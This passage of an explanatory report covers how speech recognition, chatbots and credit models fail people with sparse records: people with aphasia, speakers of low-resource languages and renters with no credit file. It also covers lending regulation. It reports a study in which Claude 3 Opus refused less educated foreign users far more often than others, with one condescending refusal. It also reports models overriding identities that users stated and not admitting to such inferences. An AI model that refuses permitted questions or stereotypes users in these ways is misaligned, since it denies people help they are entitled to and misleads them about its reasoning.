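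Developers can reduce the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text when transcribing the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had flagged. It got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them, which its developers fixed by deleting any word with an estimated duration of less than a twentieth of a second.

### Which speakers get the most errors

Koenecke's team later compared six commercial services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the average word error rate across the services, calculated from October 2023 transcripts.

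| Speakers | People recorded | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia (mildest) | 98 | 12% |
| Conduction aphasia | 32 | 16% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 19 | 18% |
| Broca's aphasia | 89 | 22% |
| Global aphasia (most severe) | 12 | 31% |

A single figure for "people with aphasia" would mostly reflect the milder cases. It could also lead a clinic to choose the wrong product, since Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. The ranking also depends on what counts as an error. Whisper did better than Amazon's service when the researchers kept repeated words and phrases in the transcripts, but did worse when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the transcripts without repetitions, which they felt were closest to what they had meant to say.

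The gap has persisted since those 2023 systems. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four systems in which the best had a median word error rate of about 21 percent for people with aphasia. All four also tended to lose verbs.

Error rates vary even more for speakers with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to articulate. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The leading systems got 1 to 2 percent of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every system got more than 51 percent wrong for severe cases. The study had just two speakers with mild dysarthria and four with severe, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

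Speech recognition accuracy varies with accent and ethnicity even among people without a speech disorder. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every model. With Whisper large-v3, the rate was 10.2 percent for Black speakers and 9.4 percent for White speakers. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model, it was 8.5 and 2.8 percent. Choosing between these two models by the gap alone would favor Whisper, even though Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both groups. Because everyone read the same sentences, the test leaves out the grammar and vocabulary of dialects, so gaps may be larger in ordinary conversation.

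A model upgrade can raise the error rate for one group while lowering the average. On a second set of recordings, moving from Whisper's medium version to large-v3 cut the overall error rate from 12.6 to 11.0 percent but raised it from 13.2 to 19.0 percent for speakers with Indian accents. Half of large-v3's errors for these speakers were inserted words. Most of these insertions were repetition loops or filler, but about 9 percent changed the meaning. For example, a sentence about growing sea monkeys became one about going to see what happens.

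### Recordings help more than descriptions

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple remedy, telling the system about the speaker. Ten models were given a speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of their speech along with the recording. This made almost no difference or made the transcripts worse. One model seemed to improve, but it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it, and any clear instruction would have helped. In a closer check of two models, another speaker's diagnosis and ratings worked as well as the right ones.

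Training on similar speakers did help. The researchers trained a model on recordings from about 350 people with dysarthria and tested it on people whose recordings were not in the training data. They repeated this until they had tested all 437 speakers. The word error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.7 percent. In the terms used earlier for credit models, much of the error came from having too few training cases, a problem that extra facts about each person can't fix.

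When a general speech model does badly on someone, training it on recordings of that person can help. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy whom strangers struggle to understand, trained Whisper on a few hundred sentences of his own speech. The word error rate on 100 new sentences fell from 30 to 12 percent. He did the training on his own equipment and built a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice. The result covers one speaker, but there was reason to expect it because his family and friends had already learned to understand him. The method takes a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing. People whose speech is deteriorating, as often happens with the nerve disease ALS, might have to repeat the process.

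### Languages with little text

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a collection of over 4 billion non-English web documents that developers use to train AI models. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the collection. On a set of tests in 14 African languages, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0, compared with 81.0 in English. The gap was small for sorting requests by purpose (84.4 against 87.8) and large for math problems (59.9 against 82.4).

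GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models do better. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that performance gaps between languages had nearly closed on a math test and a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. But the math test covers only 10 languages besides English and the multiple-choice test only 28, out of more than 7,000 in the world.

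Language models score much lower in languages with the least text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) sorted languages into tiers by how much text they have and tested six families of models on questions where guessing would score 50 percent. The best models scored almost 99 percent in the top tier, while all of them scored between 60 and 69 percent in the lowest. Scores varied widely among languages in the lowest tier, so the average doesn't reliably show how models do in any one of them. Turning Google's Gemma 3 from a base model into an assistant, the version most people use, lowered its scores by about 5 points in the lowest tier and 3.5 in the top one.

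Facts carry over between languages less well than math does. Bajpai and colleagues tested models on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, asking each question in that language and in translation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models kept about 82 percent of their accuracy when the questions were translated. The 120-billion-parameter version answered more translated questions correctly than the 20-billion one (25.4 against 18.0 percent), but only because it also answered more of them correctly in the original language.

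The gap in points can therefore mislead a buyer. On the multiple-choice test, the gap was 2.7 points for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest, yet the largest retained more of its English performance. A company serving Swahili speakers should look first at accuracy in Swahili.

Models also seem to invent facts more often in smaller languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher rates in Danish, and especially Icelandic, than in English or German. Part of the difference may come from models splitting unfamiliar words into more pieces, which gives a checker more pieces to flag. Counting false answers instead of false pieces would avoid this.

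### Guessing who the user is

A system with no history of a user has only clues from the conversation, such as a name, a turn of phrase or a hobby. If the model treats these as signs of a group, it may answer as it would answer a typical member, much as a lender with no record of an applicant uses a group's average. Researchers call this implicit personalization. For example, many people without a credit file are young, so a chatbot might tell the 34-year-old renter to ask her parents to co-sign. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with the politics it infers, lists earlier findings that models gave stereotyped answers when they inferred a user's race, gender, age, income or disability.

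In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured whether such cues change the facts a user receives. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native English speakers than with no biography. The drop was largest for users in both groups.

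Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. The other two models showed no such rise. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Refusing is a good response when a model has learned nothing about a subject, as with little-known people, but Claude gave other users the correct answer to some of the questions it refused here.

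The models tested are now old. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers say these may caricature people and exaggerate the effect. Few users introduce themselves this way. The study is good evidence that a description of the user can change whether an answer is right, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used subtler cues. They built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. Only some users state their age, gender, race or social class at the start. Users then mention either neutral things, such as bread or watching movies, or things that stereotypes link to a group. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to find out which group the model had assigned to the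 user.

All three models tested inferred the user's group from the stereotyped items, especially for gender and race, and this sometimes overrode what the user had said. After a user introduced himself as a man and asked about hobbies such as clothing design, a model could come to treat him as a woman. The researchers largely corrected this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. These were small open models, and a company that uses a larger one through the developer's website can't make that adjustment.

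Asking a chatbot whether it has made assumptions can't replace testing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models didn't report making this kind of inference when asked.

Some adaptation is useful. A person learning English may want shorter sentences, and a test should allow for that while requiring the facts to stay the same.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies ask a model to answer surveys in place of people, for example as a 70-year-old Black woman would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It found that the models misportrayed groups and that their answers varied less within those groups than real people's do.

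As an example of flattening, suppose 60 percent of a group would use a new banking app and 40 percent wouldn't. A model that answers as a typical member might say yes 95 times out of 100. Asking it 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of 95 percent, but that is still 35 points too high. Only 5 percent of the answers would represent the 40 percent who don't want the app, whose reasons the company most needs to hear.

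Misportrayal probably has a different cause. People rarely state their race or age when they write online, so much of the text that names a group may come from outsiders writing about it. This would affect small groups most, because they have written less themselves.

Companies are most tempted to simulate groups that are hard to recruit, and they have the fewest real answers from those groups to check the simulations against. Fifty real interviews would expose the error in the banking example, since the margin of error would be about 14 points. The company should compare the spread of answers as well as the average.

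### Judging applications with something missing

A language model that screens job or loan applications has to interpret a two-year gap in a résumé or a blank credit history. There are few published tests of how models do this. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how much they agreed that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without. It also asked them about the opposite statement, since a model may tend to agree with anything. All ten leaned in favor of candidates with gaps.

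That finding concerns opinions, and a model could express this opinion and still rank the résumé with the gap lower. *BiasLab* also notes that no published study has established whether people with gaps perform as well, so there is no known correct answer to compare with. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in résumé screening generally. Few studies have checked whether the decisions are sound, because auditors lack résumés whose proper ranking is known and which the models haven't already learned from.

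A lender can learn what a model assumes without knowing who would repay. It takes one loan application and makes several versions that differ only in the credit history:

- five years of on-time payments
- no mention of credit history
- "Credit history: none"
- "Credit history: none. Has paid rent on time for 12 years."

The test then counts approvals, refusals and requests for more information. If the model treats "none" like a record of missed payments, it is counting a lack of evidence against the renter. If adding the rent payments changes nothing, the model is not using the renter's best evidence. Asking for the missing facts is often the right response, but a screening tool that can only approve or refuse cannot do so.

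### Matched prompts and enough cases

A company can test a chatbot as in the loan test, by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. It collects questions with known answers, asks each one with and without a cue such as "English is my second language", and counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals. It should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the cue, because a change in the answers may come from the extra words and not from what they reveal about the user. Moure and colleagues found that random text made transcripts almost as bad as a clinical description did.

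The number of cases depends on how small a difference the company needs to detect. A standard formula for the number per group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' error rates. The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
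|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | about 100 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 1.2% and 1.7% | about 9,000 |

The last row matches the rates of invented text that Koenecke and colleagues found. Their sample of 7,805 recordings from the control group and 5,335 from people with aphasia was somewhat small for a difference of that size, although the result was statistically significant.

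Companies rarely test small groups because random samples include too few of their members. Aphasia affects about 0.06 percent of people, so a company would need to sample more than a million users at random to include 680 with aphasia. Instead, it has to recruit them deliberately or use an existing collection, such as the Speech Accessibility Project, which supplied the recordings for Moure and colleagues' study and has 959 speakers across five conditions.

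Recordings from the same person give less information about a system's error rate than the same number of recordings from different people. Suppose a company collects 57 clips from each of 12 people with global aphasia. If a fifth of the variation in errors comes from differences between speakers, the 684 clips give only about as much information as 56 clips from 56 different people. Recruiting more speakers would improve the estimate far more than recording the same 12 for longer.

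Tests with matched text prompts need fewer cases because they use the same questions for both groups. Suppose adding a cue about the user raises the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, with 6 percent of questions answered wrongly only with the cue and 1 percent only without it. About 220 questions, each asked with and without the cue, would be enough to detect the change. A company can therefore test for unequal answers to non-native speakers in an afternoon, while a fair test of its speech recognition may take months of recruiting.

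### What memory can fix

Since 2024, ChatGPT has had a memory feature that keeps details about a user between conversations, which should reduce guesswork. If the system has stored that the renter is 34 and has rented for 12 years, it has less reason to treat her as a student.

Memory does little for someone whose group is rare in the training data. A stored note that a user speaks Wolof doesn't teach the model Wolof, and a note about dysarthria would probably help no more than the diagnoses Moure and colleagues supplied. Condado's recordings helped because he used them to train the model.

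A stored note can also preserve a wrong guess. Suppose the renter asks about food banks on behalf of a neighbor, and the system records that she is short of money. That mistake may affect every later answer about loans or holidays. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned that memory could carry unequal treatment from one conversation into the next. Their experiment used artificial biographies, but it resembles memory quite closely because both put a short description of the user before each question.

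Correcting the note also may not correct the answers. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations, a model could drift away from the gender a user had stated within a few turns, once the user discussed hobbies stereotypically linked to another group.

A company can test this with three copies of the same invented user, each of which asks the question about food banks. Memory is off for the first copy and on for the other two, and the third later tells the system that the question was for a neighbor. The company then opens a new conversation for each copy and asks the same set of about 220 questions, some about money and some not. If the third copy's answers still look like the second's, the correction hasn't worked, and users need a way to see and delete what the system has stored.

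## Deciding what to do when the record stays thin

Suppose the renter applies for her car loan again, and the lender has tried every source it can reach. Her landlord doesn't report rent, she has no loyalty card, and the lender's data supplier doesn't connect to her bank. The lender must still decide. It can refuse, approve her at a price based on the average for people like her, ask her for more evidence, pass the case to a person, or start with a small loan.

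In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 identical-looking applicants have a 4 percent risk of default and half have a 20 percent risk, so each looks like a 12 percent risk, above the lender's 10 percent cutoff. A full loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if not.

| Choice | Lender's gain or loss | Safe applicants who get a full loan |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | $0 | 0 of 500 |
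| Approve everyone at the usual price | −$20,000 | 500 |
| Approve everyone and charge $123 instead of $100 | about $0 | 500, if none leave |
| Get evidence that is right 80% of the time | $14,000, less the cost of the evidence | 400 |
| Pay a reviewer $10 a case who is right 70% of the time | −$4,000 | 350 |
| Make three small loans, then a full one | −$2,600 | 442 |

Refusing these applicants adds no loss to the lender's accounts. But the 880 people who would have repaid go without loans, and the lender will know no more about the next 1,000 applicants.

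A lender that charges everyone the average price of $123 can accept all applicants, but the safe borrowers pay for the risky ones. If the lender knew who was safe, it could break even by charging them $37.50 and the others $225. If half the safe borrowers leave because $123 is too much, the average risk of those who stay rises to 14.7 percent and the break-even price to $155, which drives out more safe borrowers. Higher charges can also make a loan harder to repay.

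Asking for evidence moves the work to the applicant. For the renter, asking is probably the best option, because she could collect twelve years of rent receipts in an hour and the lender would otherwise never see them. It works less well for someone who pays rent in cash to a relative. A lender should ask only for evidence that could change its decision, and should be able to check that the evidence is real.

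### What three small loans cost

A starter loan is a small loan that a lender makes partly to learn whether the borrower repays. If the lender makes one to each of the 1,000 applicants, 20 of the safe people and 100 of the risky people default, leaving 480 safe and 400 risky people who have repaid. On a second loan, 19 of these safe people and 80 of these risky people would default, which gives the 11.3 percent default rate mentioned earlier for someone who has repaid once.

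The table shows the applicants over the three repayments they need to meet the cutoff. It assumes that a starter loan is a tenth the size of a full one, so it earns $10 if repaid and loses $90 if not.

| Starter loan | Borrowers | Defaults | Lender's loss | Estimated risk of those who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 120 | $2,000 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 880 | 99 | $1,120 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 781 | 82 | $435 | 9.9% |

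The lender loses about $3,600 on the starter loans, compared with $20,000 if it gave everyone a full loan, and 698 people qualify for a full loan. They barely meet the cutoff, so their first full loans earn the lender only about $900 in total. The lender comes out ahead when those who repay take a second full loan, which earns it about $5,000 in total. If half the successful borrowers go to a rival after their third starter loan, the lender is still about $600 short after the second full loans. This gives lenders a reason not to report starter loans to a credit bureau, although borrowers need those reports to get credit elsewhere.

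The lender could cover the defaults by charging about $11.50 per starter loan instead of $10. Running costs matter more, because at $5 a loan they add about $13,300 and raise the break-even charge to about $17. This is one reason small loans are expensive.

Learning this way also hurts borrowers. About 302 default on one of the three loans, including 58 safe people who were unlucky. The safe people who repay have to wait, and the renter may need the car now.

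These figures assume that each person's chance of default is the same on every loan, small or large, and that repayments are independent. Real repayments are probably less informative. A person who keeps a job for three months may repay three monthly loans and then lose the job, so the three repayments are closer to one piece of evidence. Some people will also take care to repay a small loan because they want a bigger one. If risky borrowers defaulted on only 8 percent of starter loans, three repayments would lower the estimate to just 11.5 percent, and it would take 13 to get under the cutoff. A lender can check by tracking people who move up to full loans. If they default at well over 9.9 percent, its starter loans are too easy to repay.

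### Reporting how unsure a score is

Two applicants can both have an estimated risk of 9.9 percent when one estimate is much more certain than the other. One applicant has 20 accounts and a long history, and his true risk is almost certainly between 9 and 11 percent. The other has repaid three starter loans, so there is a 63 percent chance that her risk is 4 percent and a 37 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The lender expects the same profit from a single loan to either of them, but more evidence could change its decision about her and is unlikely to change its decision about him. If each score came with an interval, such as "9 to 11 percent" or "4 to 20 percent", the lender could see which applicants are worth asking for more information.

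Lenders need to know how a vendor calculated an interval. A common method is to retrain the model many times on random redraws of past borrowers and record how much an applicant's prediction moves. This measures the effect of too few training cases but misses noise, the differences between people whose records look alike. If the lender had repayment results for a million people with records like those of the 1,000 applicants, every retrained model would predict a risk of about 12 percent for each applicant. The interval would run from about 11.9 to 12.1 percent, although nobody in the group has a 12 percent risk. A narrow interval may show only that the model has a good estimate of the group's average risk.

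An interval also has to contain the true value as often as the vendor promises. Say a model estimates each applicant's monthly income from other data and gives an interval that should contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 have thick files, and the interval is right for 92 percent of them. It is right for only 72 percent of the 1,000 with thin files. The overall rate is 90 percent, so the vendor meets its promise on average even though the interval is wrong much more often for people with thin files.

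The lender can fix this with conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of the range from past errors:

1. Set aside 99 thin-file applicants whose real income the lender has verified.
2. Calculate how far the model's estimate was from the real income for each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th error, say $900, and give each new thin-file applicant a range of $900 either side of the estimate.

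The ranges will then be right for at least 90 percent of new thin-file applicants on average, provided the 99 people are a fair sample of them. If the lender approved all 99, the guarantee doesn't cover the people it refuses. The same steps with thick files might give a range of $400, and the wider range for thin files would accurately describe what the model can do.

Predicted risks are harder to check, because a lender never sees anyone's true risk, only whether they default. It can compare predicted and actual default rates for all thin-file borrowers whose predicted risk is about 10 percent. With 50 such borrowers, the actual rate could easily fall anywhere between 2 and 18 percent by chance, even if the predictions are right. Narrowing that range to 8 to 12 percent takes about 900 borrowers.

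### When a model declines to answer

When a model's confidence is too low, it can give no prediction instead of a wide interval. Researchers call this selective classification, or abstaining. FICO's minimum requirements for a credit file are a simple version of this.

Abstaining usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model predicts whether 900 people with thick files and 100 people with thin files will repay their loans.

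| | Right before abstaining | Cases with no answer | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick files | 810 of 900 (90%) | 180 | 690 of 720 (96%) |
| Thin files | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Everyone | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 220 | 732 of 780 (94%) |

Letting the model abstain when its confidence is low removes two thirds of its mistakes about people with thick files, because its confidence is usually low when it is wrong about them. For people with thin files, the model is as confident when wrong as when right, so abstaining doesn't improve accuracy, and the accuracy gap between the two groups grows from 20 points to 26. People with thin files are also twice as likely to get no answer.

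*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can improve its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Jones and colleagues called this problem insidious because the better average makes the system seem to be working. Whether a group benefits depends on how the model's confidence is spread across its right and wrong answers for that group. Abstaining could still work well if the model was equally accurate for every group beforehand.

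Chen and colleagues' proof about noisy records implies that this condition is hard to meet for thin files, so abstaining is a poor substitute for more evidence.

Jones and colleagues left open how to account for the cost of abstaining and for unequal numbers of unanswered cases across groups. In lending, that cost depends on how the lender handles an unanswered case. If a model abstains on 40 percent of people with thin files and the lender treats "no answer" as a refusal, the lender refuses all of those people. Lenders should count unanswered cases by group and record what happened to each one.

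### Whether a person judges thin files better

Unanswered cases usually go to a human reviewer. A reviewer can learn things that no database holds, as the loan officer in the earlier example did by calling employers. But a reviewer who reads only the same thin file has no more facts than the model had, and may just guess.

Karlan and Zinman's trial in South Africa gives some reason to doubt reviewers' first judgments, since applicants whom loan officers had rejected benefited from a second chance. But the trial measured how borrowers fared, not which judgments best predicted repayment, and it didn't compare the officers with a model. It therefore can't show whether people judge thin files better than models do.

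A lender can test whether its own staff judge these cases better than a coin toss would. A reviewer writes down "safe" or "risky" for each case the model left unanswered, before seeing any score, and the lender makes every applicant a starter loan whatever the verdict. If the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, about 350 loans would probably be enough to show that the verdicts beat a coin toss; at 70 percent, it would take about 800. The lender can use the same loans to see whether the model's own best guess would have done as well.

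Review also has to add more profit than it costs. For the 1,000 applicants, a reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time adds $6 of profit per case, which covers 12 minutes of work at $30 an hour. On loans ten times as large, the same reviewer adds $60 per case, which covers two hours. Careful review therefore makes sense for a car loan or a mortgage, but for a $500 loan it would probably cost more than making the loan without it.

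### Ask, admit ignorance, or answer for anyone

A generative system with little data about a person has similar choices. It can respond with a question, a statement that it lacks the information, or an answer that holds for anyone. It can also guess, which resembles charging the average price, except that the user usually doesn't know the answer is a guess.

Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they have never had a credit card and want a car loan. Seventy are students whose parents could co-sign, and 30 are older renters. A chatbot that assumes they are all students gives the 30 renters useless advice. Asking "Do you pay rent, and can you show it?" takes each person a few seconds and corrects the advice for all 30. The question is worth asking because the answer changes the advice. A chatbot doesn't need to ask someone's age to explain what an interest rate is.

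When a user doesn't want to give personal details, a chatbot should give an answer that holds for anyone, even though it will be less helpful than tailored advice. For example, it could tell someone asking about credit that lenders use different scores, that some accept rent or bank records, and that it is worth asking a lender what it uses before applying.

Asking the user questions helps less when the sparse record belongs to someone else. If the landlord asks about the renter, the chatbot can ask him for her town and occupation, which may rule out a namesake, but he can't supply her history. The system should then say that it has no reliable information. A wrong guess could keep her from getting the apartment while doing the landlord little harm, so how often a model guesses matters even to people who never use it.

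Saying "I don't know" has drawbacks too, and they can affect some groups more than others, as Claude 3 Opus's refusals did. A company should count these answers by group, as a lender should count unanswered applications. In a transcript, the equivalent of "I don't know" is marking a passage as unclear, which gives a doctor a visible gap to ask about instead of an invented sentence.

### What a US lender must tell the applicant

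In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which is part of that regulation, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to give its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, either in the notice or on request. The lender can't say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

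The official form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience" among the reasons a lender can give. If the lender refused the renter for one of these reasons, the notice can contain little more. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the renter might never learn that her rent receipts could have helped.

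If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives for a refusal must be factors that the system scored. One accepted method of finding the main reasons compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Say the renter gets 0 points for length of credit history, where people who barely passed average 45, and 20 points for bank balance, where they average 30. Length of history is the main reason she was refused, and bank balance is the second. A lender that scores phone use would have to list a factor such as "number of texts sent" if it was a main reason, even if it looked odd to the applicant. If a person refuses a case that the score left undecided, the notice must draw on both the score and the person's judgment.

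These rules also allow lenders to ask for more evidence. If an application lacks something the applicant can supply, the lender may send a written notice that lists what it needs, sets a reasonable deadline, and warns that it will otherwise stop considering the application. It can't give "incomplete" as the reason for refusing if it already had enough information to decide. If the lender offers a starter loan instead of the loan requested, that is a counteroffer. If the applicant hasn't accepted it within 90 days, the lender must send a refusal notice, which it may combine with the offer.

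A lender's chatbot could trigger these duties as well. If a customer asks whether she would qualify, and the lender evaluates her information and tells her it wouldn't approve her, that counts as denying an application.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew many of its guidance documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They included circulars on refusal notices when lenders use complex algorithms and on the use of sample forms, a bulletin on reporting rental information, and advice on matching records by name alone. The regulation itself requires specific reasons for a refusal, so lenders with complicated models must still give them.

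### Changes to US fair-lending and bank-data rules

Until this summer, Regulation B also recognized an "effects test", usually called disparate impact. A lender could break the law with a neutral policy that disproportionately affected a protected group and lacked adequate justification. Refusing everyone without a credit file could well be such a policy, because Black and Hispanic adults probably lack files or scores more often than others. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, the CFPB concluded that the act doesn't authorize disparate-impact claims.

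The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations have sued, arguing that the agency exceeded its authority. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal.

Lenders still have reasons to compare approvals by group. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and disparate-impact liability still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so in a state without a disparate-impact law, the same refusal policy could be open to a disparate-impact challenge for a home loan but not for a car loan.

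The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let for-profit lenders design loans for groups that would probably not qualify under their usual standards. Lenders could previously limit a program to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The new limits probably matter less for a starter-loan program open to anyone with no credit file, because it doesn't select people that way.

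Access to bank data is also unsettled. A 2024 CFPB rule would require banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, to share 24 months of a customer's transactions with firms she authorizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. Those 24 months would cover two of the renter's twelve years of payments. The largest institutions were due to comply in April 2026, but a court suspended the compliance dates on October 29, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page.

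In August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposal to replace its 2024 open banking rule for White House review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) describes fees as the most closely watched question. The 2024 rule generally barred banks from charging for access to customer data, and the agency has asked whether to allow such charges. The review was still under way in October, according to Bloom Credit (2026), which sells credit-data services.

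Data fees, even modest ones, could matter most for small loans. In the 1,000-applicant example, bank data that is right 80 percent of the time is worth $14 per applicant on a full loan and $1.40 on a loan a tenth the size. With a $2 fee, the data would be worth buying only for the larger loan, so lenders would have less reason to use it for first-time borrowers who need small loans.

### Automated decisions and credit scoring in the EU

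Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as a refusal of credit. A lender can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant can then ask for a person to step in and contest the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender would therefore have a weak defense if its reviewer approved whatever the score suggested.

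The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a right for loan applicants to ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review by a person when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay. Countries must apply the directive from November 20, 2026. The renter could use this right to show her receipts after a refusal.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements on training data quality and human oversight. Those requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026.

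The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lenders that don't record ethnicity, for example, can't easily check whether the people with thin files they refuse come mostly from one group.
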